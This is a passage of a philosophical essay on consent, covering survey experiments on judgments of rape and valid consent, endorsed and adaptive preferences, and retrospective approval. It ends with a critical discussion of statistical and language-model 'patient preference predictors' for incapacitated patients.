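The women mistakenly saw nonconsensual sex as slightly less like rape when it was desired, and consensual sex as slightly more like rape when it was not. The mistake about consensual sex was larger. These readers' judgments leaned a little toward what the Canadian Supreme Court's definition in *Ewanchuk* would require if the word "wanted" were taken literally.

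Hills and colleagues then asked another 88 students to say yes or no to whether each story described rape. The students said yes to only 65% of the nonconsensual stories and 9% of the consensual ones. Whether the sex was wanted had no overall effect on their answers, though it mattered in combination with consent and pleasure. In the second experiment, 155 students imagined themselves either as the person who started the sex or as the other person. The role they imagined made no overall difference to how much the stories seemed like rape.

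The third experiment, with 104 students, used more aggressive stories. Ratings rose, and wanting now made little difference to how students rated the nonconsensual stories, though it still made a large difference for the consensual ones. Students who imagined starting the sex rated consensual stories 4.29 when the other person did not want it and 2.30 when the other person did. Perhaps violence matched the students' picture of rape so well that they no longer looked for other clues.

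Before the fourth experiment, 60 students watched a British government film about abuse in teenage relationships. They then judged whether each story met the legal definition of rape. When the person had wanted the sex but had not consented to it, students said that it did 79% of the time if the sex was not pleasurable and 27% of the time if it was. Pleasure has even less to do with consent than desire does. Hills and colleagues point out that people can become physically aroused during an assault that they find frightening and unpleasant.

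These experiments show that students consider more than consent when they decide whether something is rape, but they show less clearly how much wanting affects that decision, because the stories differed in many ways besides the three the researchers were studying. For example, one mentioned a cheating partner and another a missing condom. These differences may help explain the puzzling result that students sometimes thought nonconsensual sex without pleasure was *more* like rape when the person had wanted it.

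Some of the stories also left room for doubt about whether the partner consented. In one, a partner refuses sex but, after "you" persist, takes part and enjoys it a lot. The researchers classify this as nonconsensual, but a reader might think the partner eventually agreed, as Lee did. Before the experiments, small groups of students had correctly identified which stories involved consent, so most readers probably understood what the researchers meant. Still, the students who did not call such a story rape may have thought the partner changed their mind, in which case they were not treating desire as consent.

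The first group also rated how distressing they would find each encounter. Averaged across levels of pleasure, they gave unwanted but consensual sex about 5.0 out of 8, nearly the same as the 5.2 they gave to sex that was wanted but not consensual. Hills and colleagues conclude that unwanted consensual sex can be as psychologically damaging as rape. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured what students imagined they would feel. People who have actually agreed to unwanted sex, including O'Sullivan and Allgeier's diarists and the Finnish adults, mostly report that it turned out well. A two-sentence story can leave out the affection that makes a person glad to have agreed.

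### What people hear in the word "consent"

Some of the confusion may come from the word "consent" itself. In *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025) studied what people ordinarily convey when they say they consent. Across their studies, 1,232 participants judged whether expressions of consent sounded acceptable in various contexts and said what they would infer from them. The researchers also analyzed language by computer.

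The researchers found that people associate consenting with being on the receiving end of someone else's action. People also infer that a speaker who consents has what the researchers call an *instrumental* desire for that action, meaning that the speaker accepts it for the sake of something else. For example, a patient who consents to an operation accepts the surgeon's cutting in order to get well. These findings support Ichikawa and MacKinnon's observation that "consent" is an odd word for sex that a person sought or was glad to have.

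But what a word usually conveys is not always part of its meaning. Someone who says he ate some of the biscuits suggests that he left a few, but he can add without contradiction that he ate them all. In the same way, a patient can say, "I consent, and I have been looking forward to this for months." Nor does the person who consents have to be the one acted on. When Ichikawa's friend consents to read a draft, she is the one who reads. Garzón and colleagues therefore present their results as describing *typical* consent.

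Participants thought instrumental desire was not a good enough standard for sex, but they did not reject it in the same way in other contexts. The researchers suggest that this could explain why many people doubt that consent is enough to make sex acceptable. Saying "I consent" suggests that a person is putting up with something for the sake of a further goal, and people expect more than that from sex.

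This is a plausible explanation of the doubt, but it does not show that the doubt is justified. A person might find instrumental desire inadequate because sex without any other desire seems sad or second-rate, or because it seems impermissible. Wertheimer distinguishes these complaints when he separates bad sex from impermissible sex. Someone who thought such sex impermissible would have to condemn the wife who comforted her husband and the students who had sex to please a partner. It seems more likely that people want good sex to involve more than consent, and they can want this while still believing that consent gives permission.

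### Which facts make a yes count

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked people directly whether someone's yes counted as consent. In their first study, 364 Americans recruited online each read about a person who says yes to surgery, to sex after a date or to a police search of his home. In the medical story, a doctor offers Marvin an operation on his ankle. One version of Marvin weighs the risks and considers what he really wants before saying yes, another is able to do this but says yes without thinking, and a third is unable to do it.

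Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Marvin, or the person in one of the other stories, had given valid consent. The ratings were 5.98 for the thoughtful person, 6.38 for the careless one and 4.78 for the one who lacked the ability to decide properly. Yet participants thought the careless person was less likely than the thoughtful one to have made the right choice, so they did not treat a bad decision as a failure to consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that the careless person scored highest because some participants were objecting to the story's apparent hint that his yes might not count.

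In a second study, with 384 participants, the researchers made the careless decisions worse. Marvin agrees to surgery on an impulse, under peer pressure, without finding out the facts or because of a superstition. The story adds that surgery is the wrong choice for him and that he would have refused if he had decided properly. His consent still scored 5.93, against 6.15 for a Marvin who decided well, a difference too small to rule out chance. An additional analysis gave only weak evidence that there was no difference. Participants again gave a lower score, 5.21, to a Marvin who lacked the relevant ability.

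These scores are surprising if people confuse wanting with consenting as readily as the British students seemed to. The different questions may explain this. Asking "Is this rape?" prompts people to think about how bad an experience was, which depends partly on desire and pleasure, while asking "Did the doctor have Marvin's permission?" prompts them to think about what Marvin did. People may understand the difference between wanting and permitting quite well and still overlook it when the question is about harm.

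The third study looked at what people think follows from consent. In its scenario, Jessica is in hospital when Sam asks whether he may sell her precious diamond bracelet. He wants the money and suspects she will regret it. She says yes, and he sells the bracelet to Melanie, who knows none of this. Among the 153 participants, 81% said the bracelet now belonged to Melanie if Jessica had thought carefully, 57% if she had been careless, and 21% if strong medication had left her unable to think. Most participants thought Sam did wrong by selling the bracelet when Jessica had been careless, but on average they still thought she had consented.

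In Jessica's case, unlike Marvin's, the careless version scored noticeably lower for consent than the careful one (4.80 against 5.84). Most likely, some participants did not believe the story's claim that her mind was clear. One wrote that surgery "is a lot to handle". In real life, people always have to guess at someone's abilities, and a rash decision is part of the evidence. The result also comes from a depleted sample, because the researchers excluded about half of the 303 people they recruited, mainly for failing comprehension questions about the story.

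Participants also did not treat ability as all or nothing. Marvin still scored above the middle of the scale in both of his studies when he could not make decisions properly. Only Jessica, when heavily medicated, scored clearly below it, at 2.75. So the findings better support the claim that people think inability weakens consent than the claim that they think it always prevents it.

People can also be more willing than philosophers to accept consent that rests on a mistake. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers describe earlier experiments by Sommers in which participants tended to call an encounter consensual even though one person had lied, for example about having HIV, to get the other to agree. But people do not judge every lie this way. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2025) considers the proposal that they distinguish lies about the core or nature of an act from other lies. A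 lie about the core or nature of an act may leave a person consenting to one thing and getting another, much as the complainant in *Kirkpatrick* agreed to sex with a condom and got sex without one.

Many medical ethicists hold that consent is valid only if the patient actually decides rationally or in keeping with his own values. Marvin decided carelessly, but most participants required only that he be able to decide in such a way. Their opinion does not settle who is right, but there is an argument for it. If a competent adult's consent counted only when it matched his considered values, a doctor could set aside any decision she thought he had not considered enough, and the patient would lose the control that makes consent valuable.

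## Desires a person endorses, and consent built on them

Someone asked the website AskPhilosophers whether consent matters in itself, or whether knowing "beyond any reasonable doubt" that a person wants us to do something is just as good. Haslanger (2008) replied that in most cases it is not. In her example, Alice wants to have sex with Bob but disapproves of her desire because he is married. Even if Bob knows that she desires him, Haslanger thinks it would clearly be wrong for him to pursue her on that basis, because respecting a person takes more than respecting her desires, especially if she is critical of them herself.

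Alice is divided, and Bob would be siding with the part of her that she rejects. This explains what is wrong in her case and suggests a way to defend the idea that wanting can stand in for consent. Perhaps Dana's longing for Paul to read her novel gave him no permission only because it was the wrong kind of want. A desire that a person has examined and approved of might give permission.

### Approving of a desire

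Frankfurt's 1971 account of desires about desires focuses mainly on people who want a particular desire to move them to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt writes, "a force other than his own" moves him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but does not care which one moves him to act.

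So far, Alice's desire for Bob resembles the addict's craving. Suppose she then learns that Bob and his wife have an open marriage, thinks it over and concludes that there is nothing wrong with wanting him. She now endorses her desire, but she has not decided to sleep with him. She may value the friendship more, or want to wait. If Bob climbs into her bed that night, he does so without her permission. A person can approve of a desire without deciding to act on it, so the argument from control applies to Alice's endorsed desire as it did to Dana's longing. Approving of the other person's act is not consent either. The driver thought the police were right to stop her, but she had not agreed to be stopped.

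Consent does not require endorsement either, since a person can offer sex and mean it while disapproving of her own desire. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines someone deeply committed to sexual modesty who, on one occasion, wants to have sex with the man she is having a drink with and takes the initiative. Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: *non-alienation*, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which is having the last word. If the man accepts, her life may fit her commitments less well, but he has certainly not violated her sovereignty. If he declines only because sex would be out of keeping with her principles, perhaps he has violated it.

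### Looking for the true self

People who act on another person's endorsed desires usually think they are being loyal to who that person really is. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes research suggesting that most people do not equate a person's true self with the desires the person endorses on reflection. If Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. But if she feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, they no longer see the wish as coming from her true self. Knobe's explanation is that people expect a person's true self to draw that person towards what is good, and they think avoiding heroin is good.

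To remove this influence, Knobe describes a student who loves one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should drop it for another. Neither subject is better. He reports that in cases like this, most people see the *unreflective* desire as closer to her true self.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants' judgments about a man's true self depended on their politics. Some participants read about a man who felt distaste for gay people but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed it was wrong. Liberals tended to count the first man's belief as part of his true self but not the second man's, while conservatives tended to do the reverse.

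Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two companion studies with 803 Americans, but did not repeat that experiment itself. Participants again thought that a change for the better revealed more of a person's true self than a change for the worse, though the effect was about half its original size. They also saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own politics, and this effect was much larger than before.

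This is a reason to distrust anyone who proposes to act on somebody else's "real" wishes, though it doesn't refute Frankfurt, who was not describing what most people believe. If Bob thinks love matters more than marriage vows, he will probably see Alice's desire as the real Alice and her disapproval as something her parents taught her. Her priest would say the reverse, just as sincerely. Bob can find out what Alice permits by asking her, but he could not easily check whether she endorses her desire. *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* quotes Ahlin, who thinks that observing whether a person endorses a desire would take brain-imaging technology that does not exist.

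### Preferences with a bad history

Endorsement raises a further problem when a person's consent rests on a preference she approves of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* sets out a standard objection to Frankfurt, in which a hypnotist gives someone a desire about her desires. She now approves of what she wants, but only because of the hypnotist. Frankfurt later wrote of wholehearted commitment, and then of a person's being satisfied with her motives, without "restlessness or resistance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). A skilled hypnotist or a strict family could produce that satisfaction too.

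Pettigrew's post on the Blog of the APA describes such a case. A guest admires an ornament, and his host tells him to keep it. The host always wants other people to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. Her preference is genuine, in that she states it, acts on it and endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks it would be wrong for the guest to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she had not offered it, and much less wrong than if he had threatened her.

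In another case, a patient agrees to an operation that may cure or kill them. Without it, their illness will leave them unable to work, and everything they have read, watched and learned at school has taught them that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew suggests that this consent may not be completely effective either. He objects to how these people came to have their preferences, not to the preferences themselves, since generosity can be admirable and anyone may choose to live for their work.

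But a preference can have an unjust history and still support consent. Holt has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people with stigma and material losses, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt agrees to have a child to escape this, still without wanting one. Then raising the child changes what Holt values. Holt comes to see pretend games, which once seemed dull, as part of forming a bond, and correcting the child, which once seemed authoritarian, as a way to help the child work out who to be. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent will be fully effective.

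He explains the difference by how much room each history left for free agency. The host's family punished her for wanting the wrong things, which left her little room to decide what to want. The patient had some room but lacked the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking about a life without work. Holt's partner and society unjustly forced Holt into long contact with parenthood but left Holt to make up their own mind about it, and Holt's preferences changed through attention to parenthood itself.

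This is persuasive only if Holt could have reached the opposite conclusion. A society that punishes people for being childless may also disapprove of parents who find their children boring. Holt would then have had a reason, unrelated to the games themselves, to learn to enjoy pretend games, much as the host had a reason to learn to enjoy giving things away. Pettigrew's explanation can allow for this if Holt's second consent counts as less than fully effective in such a society. But Holt's partner, and perhaps Holt too, would have trouble telling whether Holt had learned to enjoy the games because of social pressure.

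### How much consent this puts in doubt

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person forms it because some options are open to them and others are not. The usual example is the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Pettigrew (2024) observes in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that nearly everyone forms nearly all their preferences in response to their situation. If every adaptive preference weakened consent, nearly all consent would be weakened, even consent to something as ordinary as giving a present.

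Enoch narrows the problem by asking whether an injustice *to the person herself* shaped the preference. He discusses a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, in a community where women commonly do this. He argues that her preference is not autonomous even if she endorses it, and that her complete endorsement may show how deep the oppression goes. By contrast, a teenager who realises that she lacks the talent to compose, and comes to prefer philosophy to music, has suffered no injustice. If she says you can have her instruments, taking them is not theft. But if someone had lied to her about her talent, her permission might not have full force.

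Pettigrew's 2024 paper offers counterexamples. In one, a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency finds he cannot fight his society's homophobia alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists and comes to value working with them for its own sake. Oppression shaped that preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices lack autonomy. The idea of room for agency fits this case well, because the activist, like Holt, came to value the work by doing it.

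Another of Pettigrew's counterexamples is hard to reconcile with his own explanation of the host's case. In an imaginary society, boys grow up without anyone correcting them, because people believe in men's innate wisdom. Girls have plenty of freedom, but adults criticise and punish them for being selfish, cruel or violent. The women end up with better values than the men, and Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's choices lack autonomy. But the host's family also used punishment, and according to his explanation of that case, punishment leaves little room for agency.

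Pettigrew could reply that the girls had more room to judge for themselves. A parent who punishes a girl for hitting her brother can also show her his bruises, so she can see why hitting him was wrong. The host's family had nothing comparable to show her, because there is nothing wrong with wanting an ornament. This reply seems right, but it makes the value of a preference matter again, whereas Pettigrew had attributed the whole problem to the preference's history.

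Enoch accepts that many people's preferences are less than fully autonomous, which he calls sad but not implausible. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which makes this less alarming. A preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or did more to shape it. He also stresses that a person with bad options may simply have chosen the best of them. John Stuart Mill wrote about Mormon women who entered polygamous marriages. A woman who would rather be a third wife than stay single in that community may have ordinary preferences, and anyone who takes the option away leaves her worse off. Her consent still does not excuse the community for giving her so little choice, because she agreed to this marriage *rather than* to no marriage, and nobody asked her about the alternatives she never had.

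Holt's first agreement resembles hers. Holt did not want a child and agreed only to avoid the penalties, so the agreement did not rest on a preference that anyone had reshaped. Holt's partner helped impose those penalties, so he cannot use Holt's choice to excuse the pressure he applied. If that pressure was severe enough, the agreement was not valid.

### Whether it is disrespectful to refuse

If the guest refuses the ornament because of the host's childhood, he seems to be telling her that her kindness is not really hers. Rees and Ichikawa warn against treating people as unable to consent when they are able, and their warning applies here. The host grew up learning that her wishes did not count, and she may not want a guest to disregard her wish to give him the ornament too.

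Enoch says that such a judgement need not be an insult. The fault lies in the person's situation, or in those who put her there, and saying that her choice lacks one kind of autonomy does not imply that she is stupid or irresponsible. Whether to tell her so is a separate question, and telling her would sometimes do harm. But he admits that ignoring a woman's decision to marry seems to violate her sovereignty, no matter how unjust the history of her wish to marry.

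Sovereignty matters much less in the case of the ornament, because permission does not oblige anyone to use it. The guest can decline by saying that the ornament looks better on her shelf, without overruling her. A surgeon who turns a patient away may be refusing them their only chance of a cure, so she needs a much better reason than the guest does. She could instead try to give the patient what they have lacked, for example by introducing them to people who have the illness and are glad to be alive. If the patient still wants the operation after that, the surgeon has less reason to doubt the consent.

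Asking questions may not help the host. If the guest says, "Are you sure you won't miss it?", she will say she is sure, because she learned to put other people first. But little would be lost if he left the ornament where it is, and he can accept a cup of tea instead.

### Whether the fault lies in the consent or the taker

Pettigrew thinks the fault lies in the consent, which does not completely release the guest from his duty. Enoch takes a similar view of consent that results from injustice, whether or not the person who benefits committed the injustice. Someone who acts on such consent without knowing its history may be blameless, but the consent is still defective.

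Suppose the guest knows nothing about the host's family, takes the ornament home and gives it to his sister, who hears the whole story years later. If the host's consent failed, as this view implies, the ornament still belongs to the host and the sister must return it. It might be decent of her to offer, but it is hard to believe that she has been keeping someone else's property. It seems more likely that the host really gave the ornament away, and that a guest who *knows* the host's history does wrong by taking advantage of it.

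Haslanger allows for this kind of wrong. In another version of her example, Alice does not really want sex but agrees because she is afraid Bob will leave her. Haslanger thinks it would be permissible for Bob to go ahead, but that arguably they still should not have sex.

A similar question arises when one person makes a threat and another receives the consent. Enoch discusses this in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024). If Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy up unless Goodguy pays him, Goodguy's consent to hand over the money is invalid. But suppose Goodguy raises the money by selling his watch to a jeweller. The jeweller seems to own the watch, even if he knows about the threat, though he would behave badly if he used the threat to push down the price.

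The surgeon's case is different because she gains little from the patient's upbringing and has nothing to exploit. If she does wrong by operating, it is most likely because the patient did not understand the choice well enough. A person who has never come across the idea that life without work could be worth living is missing something important, much like a patient whose doctor has not mentioned an alternative treatment, and this is a familiar way for consent to fall short. So the ornament and the operation probably need different explanations, even though both involve an unjust upbringing.

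### Being glad or sorry afterwards

Holt ends up valuing parenthood. That attitude cannot have given Holt's partner permission to press Holt into it years ago, because it did not exist then. When he was deciding whether to keep pressing, he had only Holt's reluctance and his own guess about the future to go on. So he cannot settle the matter by saying that he only pushed Holt into something Holt now loves.

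Holt's gladness is also partly a result of what the partner did. If later approval counted as earlier permission, people could make it permissible to do almost anything to someone by changing that person's mind afterwards. This principle would be particularly dangerous for machines that can change the preferences they learn. It would also make past acts switch between right and wrong. Holt might be glad when the child is five, regretful when the child is fifteen and glad again when the child is twenty, but these changes would not affect whether the partner wronged Holt at the start.

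Holt can be glad of the child and still resent the pressure. Suppose the partner had secretly tampered with their contraception. Holt might love the child just as much and would still have a serious complaint against him. Holt might forgive him, but that would not mean he had done nothing wrong, because there would have to be a wrong to forgive.

Later endorsement can still make a difference from then on. Enoch thinks a person can make a preference her own by coming to approve of it autonomously, perhaps after understanding the injustice that produced it. The host might work out what her family did to her and decide that she likes being someone who gives things away. Her next gift would then be beyond reproach. She could also tell the guest that she is happy for him to keep the ornament, which would remove any doubt about his keeping it from then on. Neither her decision nor her permission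 would alter what he did on the day he took it.

Later regret does not invalidate consent. A patient who understands the risks of an ankle operation, freely agrees to it and ends up with a worse limp may wish they had refused, but the surgeon did not wrong them by operating. If later regret could invalidate consent, nobody could safely rely on it, and patients would lose the ability Bolinger described to take on the risk of misjudging their own desires. A person can generally withdraw consent before or during an act, but not after it.

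Sometimes regret is a sign that something was wrong at the time. If the patient regrets the operation because they have discovered that the surgeon hid a safer treatment, their consent was defective from the start, and would have been just as defective had the ankle healed perfectly. Suppose Holt, having come to value parenthood, freely agrees to a second child, but the baby never sleeps and Holt comes to wish they had stopped at one. The partner did not wrong Holt this time, even though Holt regrets the second child's arrival and is glad about the first's.

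## Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would want

Unlike Holt and Pettigrew's patient, many patients can't answer when somebody asks them. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key medical decision when it comes up, for example because of an injury, a stroke or delirium. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's consent to treat, and these patients cannot give it.

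In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 who collapsed at home with a cardiac arrest. Lack of oxygen damaged her brain, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. Her doctors asked her family whether to continue the feeding. S had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

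If a patient has not named anyone to decide for her, the law in most American states assigns a surrogate from a ranked list of relatives. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that the surrogate's task is to make the decision the patient would have made. Lawyers and ethicists call this standard *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and the moral claim that others should decide the same way.

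A surrogate predicts the patient's choice and authorises the doctors to act on it. Software might predict that choice better than a relative does, but it cannot by itself authorise the doctors to act.

### How often relatives guess right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients considered hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and said whether they would want a treatment, such as having their heart restarted. Their surrogates separately predicted their answers and were right 68% of the time.

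Surrogates are wrong in a third of cases, which Earp and colleagues describe as barely better than chance. That understates their accuracy, since a coin toss would get half of yes-or-no questions wrong, but their error rate is still alarming when the question is whether someone should live. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. *I Wish I Knew* describes evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

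People may mispredict a patient's wishes partly because they consult their own. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants tended to predict that their partner would decide much as they themselves would.

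### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives often guess wrong, a doctor might do as well by asking what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a very simple rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They took the rule from surveys of Americans and applied it to situations from the earlier studies. It matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates matched them in 78.4%. (Both scores beat the review's 68%, probably because these situations were easier.)

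So a rule that used no information about the individual did as well as people who had known the patient for years. The relatives' knowledge may still have been useful, because they may have been right about different patients. If a brother correctly says that most people would refuse a treatment but his sister wouldn't, the rule is wrong about her. The rule's mistakes about comas would also all be in the same direction. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A doctor who followed the majority would let the other quarter die against their wishes, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

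The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a *patient preference predictor*, which would account for differences between groups. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of people what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and would record details such as their age, gender and insurance status. They would then work out which details go with which preferences. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's details and condition, and the predictor would estimate how likely a similar person was to want the treatment.

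For S, the computer might predict that most young women with her background would not want tube feeding to continue. Her family could treat this as one more piece of evidence. Shalowitz and colleagues also considered letting such a prediction replace the surrogate, or having people choose in advance between the computer and a relative.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose a "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4, that would learn about S from S herself. It would start from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and work roughly as follows.

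1. With S's earlier permission if possible, or otherwise her surrogate's, developers would collect text that she wrote or that describes her. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Ideally, it would also include her answers to questionnaires about treatment, or to exercises that made her trade one value off against another.
2. They would train the model further on this material, a process called *fine-tuning*, so that its output reflected S and not just people in general. They could make the medical material count for more by running the model through it more times than through, say, her shopping history.
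3. Someone would describe her present condition to the model and ask what she would choose. It would also estimate how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family to take part in the decision.
4. Her family and doctors would weigh the answer with everything else they knew.

The P4 might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not. Earp and colleagues hope the P4 would be more accurate than relatives or population data, and would ease the distress of relatives who feel solely responsible for a death.

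The first step raises its own consent problem. S's emails are as private as Dana's manuscript, and S might not have permitted anyone to read them to find out what she would permit. For patients who never said whether anyone could use their data, Earp and colleagues list several options, including using only public material and going ahead without consent, but do not choose between them.

### What researchers have built and tested

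The first predictor built with machine learning came from a Swiss and German group that included two critics of the P4. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey answers from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographics, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences. They trained each model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

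Outperforming the partners in the same sample is stronger evidence than slightly exceeding the 68% in the 2006 review, because the review covered different questions. But the study tested only one yes-or-no choice, and it used statistical models rather than fine-tuned language models.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, did use a language model, but they didn't fine-tune it on anyone's letters or emails. They created 50 simulated patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. The simulated patients chose between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In another experiment, its accuracy was 53% after five examples and 64% after ten, and improved little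 after that. Current models may do better than GPT-4, which is several generations old, but real patients may be harder to predict than simulated ones.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that they are still working on a prototype of the P4. They are encouraged by a project at Stanford and Google DeepMind, in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to imitate their answers to a social survey. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates manage.

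That comparison is misleading because the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, an imitation scoring 85% would match 68% of them, the same as the surrogates' score. The project also suggests that some of the surrogates' errors arise because patients change their answers. A daughter who correctly reports what her father wanted in May will be marked wrong if he tells the researchers something else in June.

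Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied what people want from an AI proxy. In four workshops, they asked 15 participants to train a prototype to represent them in planning for future care. They analysed how participants coped with the task and which features they requested. The findings covered how much the agent should do by itself and how much control people should keep.

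No test can compare a prediction with the choice an unconscious patient would have made. Researchers can compare it with answers that people gave earlier to hypothetical questions, or with what patients say after they recover, but illness may have changed their minds by then. A language model's prediction may also change when a doctor words the question differently. Earp and colleagues accept this criticism, which they attribute to the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin and others, and reply that only building and testing the system will show how serious it is.

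### Whether statistics about other people respect the patient

Sharadin had also criticised Rid and Wendler's predictor for relying on what he called "naked statistical evidence", a phrase from debates about courts. Suppose 90 of the 100 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. If a court fined a man just because he was there, he would probably be guilty, but he could fairly complain that nobody had shown that *he* climbed the fence. S could make a similar complaint if doctors stopped feeding her because most women like her would want them to.

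According to Earp and colleagues, the philosopher Stephen John took the stricter view that a decision on a patient's behalf should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient herself used or would have used. S probably wouldn't have decided whether she wanted to live by looking up the views of other women in their twenties.

The complaint is weaker in a hospital than in a court. A court that lacks evidence about the man can let him go, but doctors have no such neutral option, since continuing to feed S against her wishes also wrongs her. If nothing is known about her as an individual, a well-founded guess is better than an arbitrary one. A husband who assumes that she would choose what he would choose is also relying on statistics, but his sample is only one person.

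Using population data can still disadvantage some people. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain little information about the preferences of marginalised patients. A predictor could be right 75% of the time overall but wrong about most members of a small religious group, and nobody could tell from the overall score.

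The P4 answers much of this objection because it would use S's own words. But *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personal data creates a different problem. If the patient's files contain clear evidence of what she wanted, nobody needs a predictor. If they don't, fine-tuning a model on her holiday photos and jokes will not provide that evidence.

Earp and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the first half of this dilemma. They imagine a P4 that supports its prediction by citing a 1990 email, in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. A search program could have found that email, and his family could have judged for themselves how seriously he meant it. But the dilemma overlooks evidence that falls between its two cases. Forty passing remarks may together show a view that no single remark expresses,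 and a family can't read thirty years of email in one night to find them.

### Whether a correct prediction is a decision

A further objection would apply even if the P4 were never wrong. Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that respecting someone's autonomy means more than delivering the "right" treatment. Even if S gets exactly what she would have chosen, she has not chosen it. Annoni thinks such tools are worth developing for other reasons, such as honouring the patient's identity and relieving her family.

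Annoni also sees a danger in saying that a prediction can respect autonomy. If it can for a patient who lacks capacity, it seemingly could for one who has it. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo because the patient would probably have approved. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that this does not follow. A competent patient's current choice has priority, and deceiving him undermines it even if the deception fits his values. When a patient can't choose, following the values she held while she could is a way of respecting her *former* autonomy, and respects it more than ignoring those values would.

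They add that if only explicit, specific, first-person consent respected autonomy, many accepted practices would violate it, such as advance directives, the broad consent people give when they donate samples to a biobank, repeat prescriptions, and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. Most of these examples are weaker than they look, because the patient did decide something. She signed the directive, donated the sample or agreed to take the drug. Only the unconscious patient has decided nothing, and doctors claim that treating her is right even though she has not consented.

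The reply to the placebo argument is sound, but Earp and colleagues also say that respect for autonomy lies on a spectrum, with actual consent near one end. This could mislead readers into thinking that a good enough prediction is nearly as good as asking, since the two would differ only in degree. Segers, in *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023), observes that such predictors raise the question of whether to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, though he does not recommend it.

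Some patients may care more about who decides than about what is decided. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often surrogates wrongly predict what patients want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports a different view from interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

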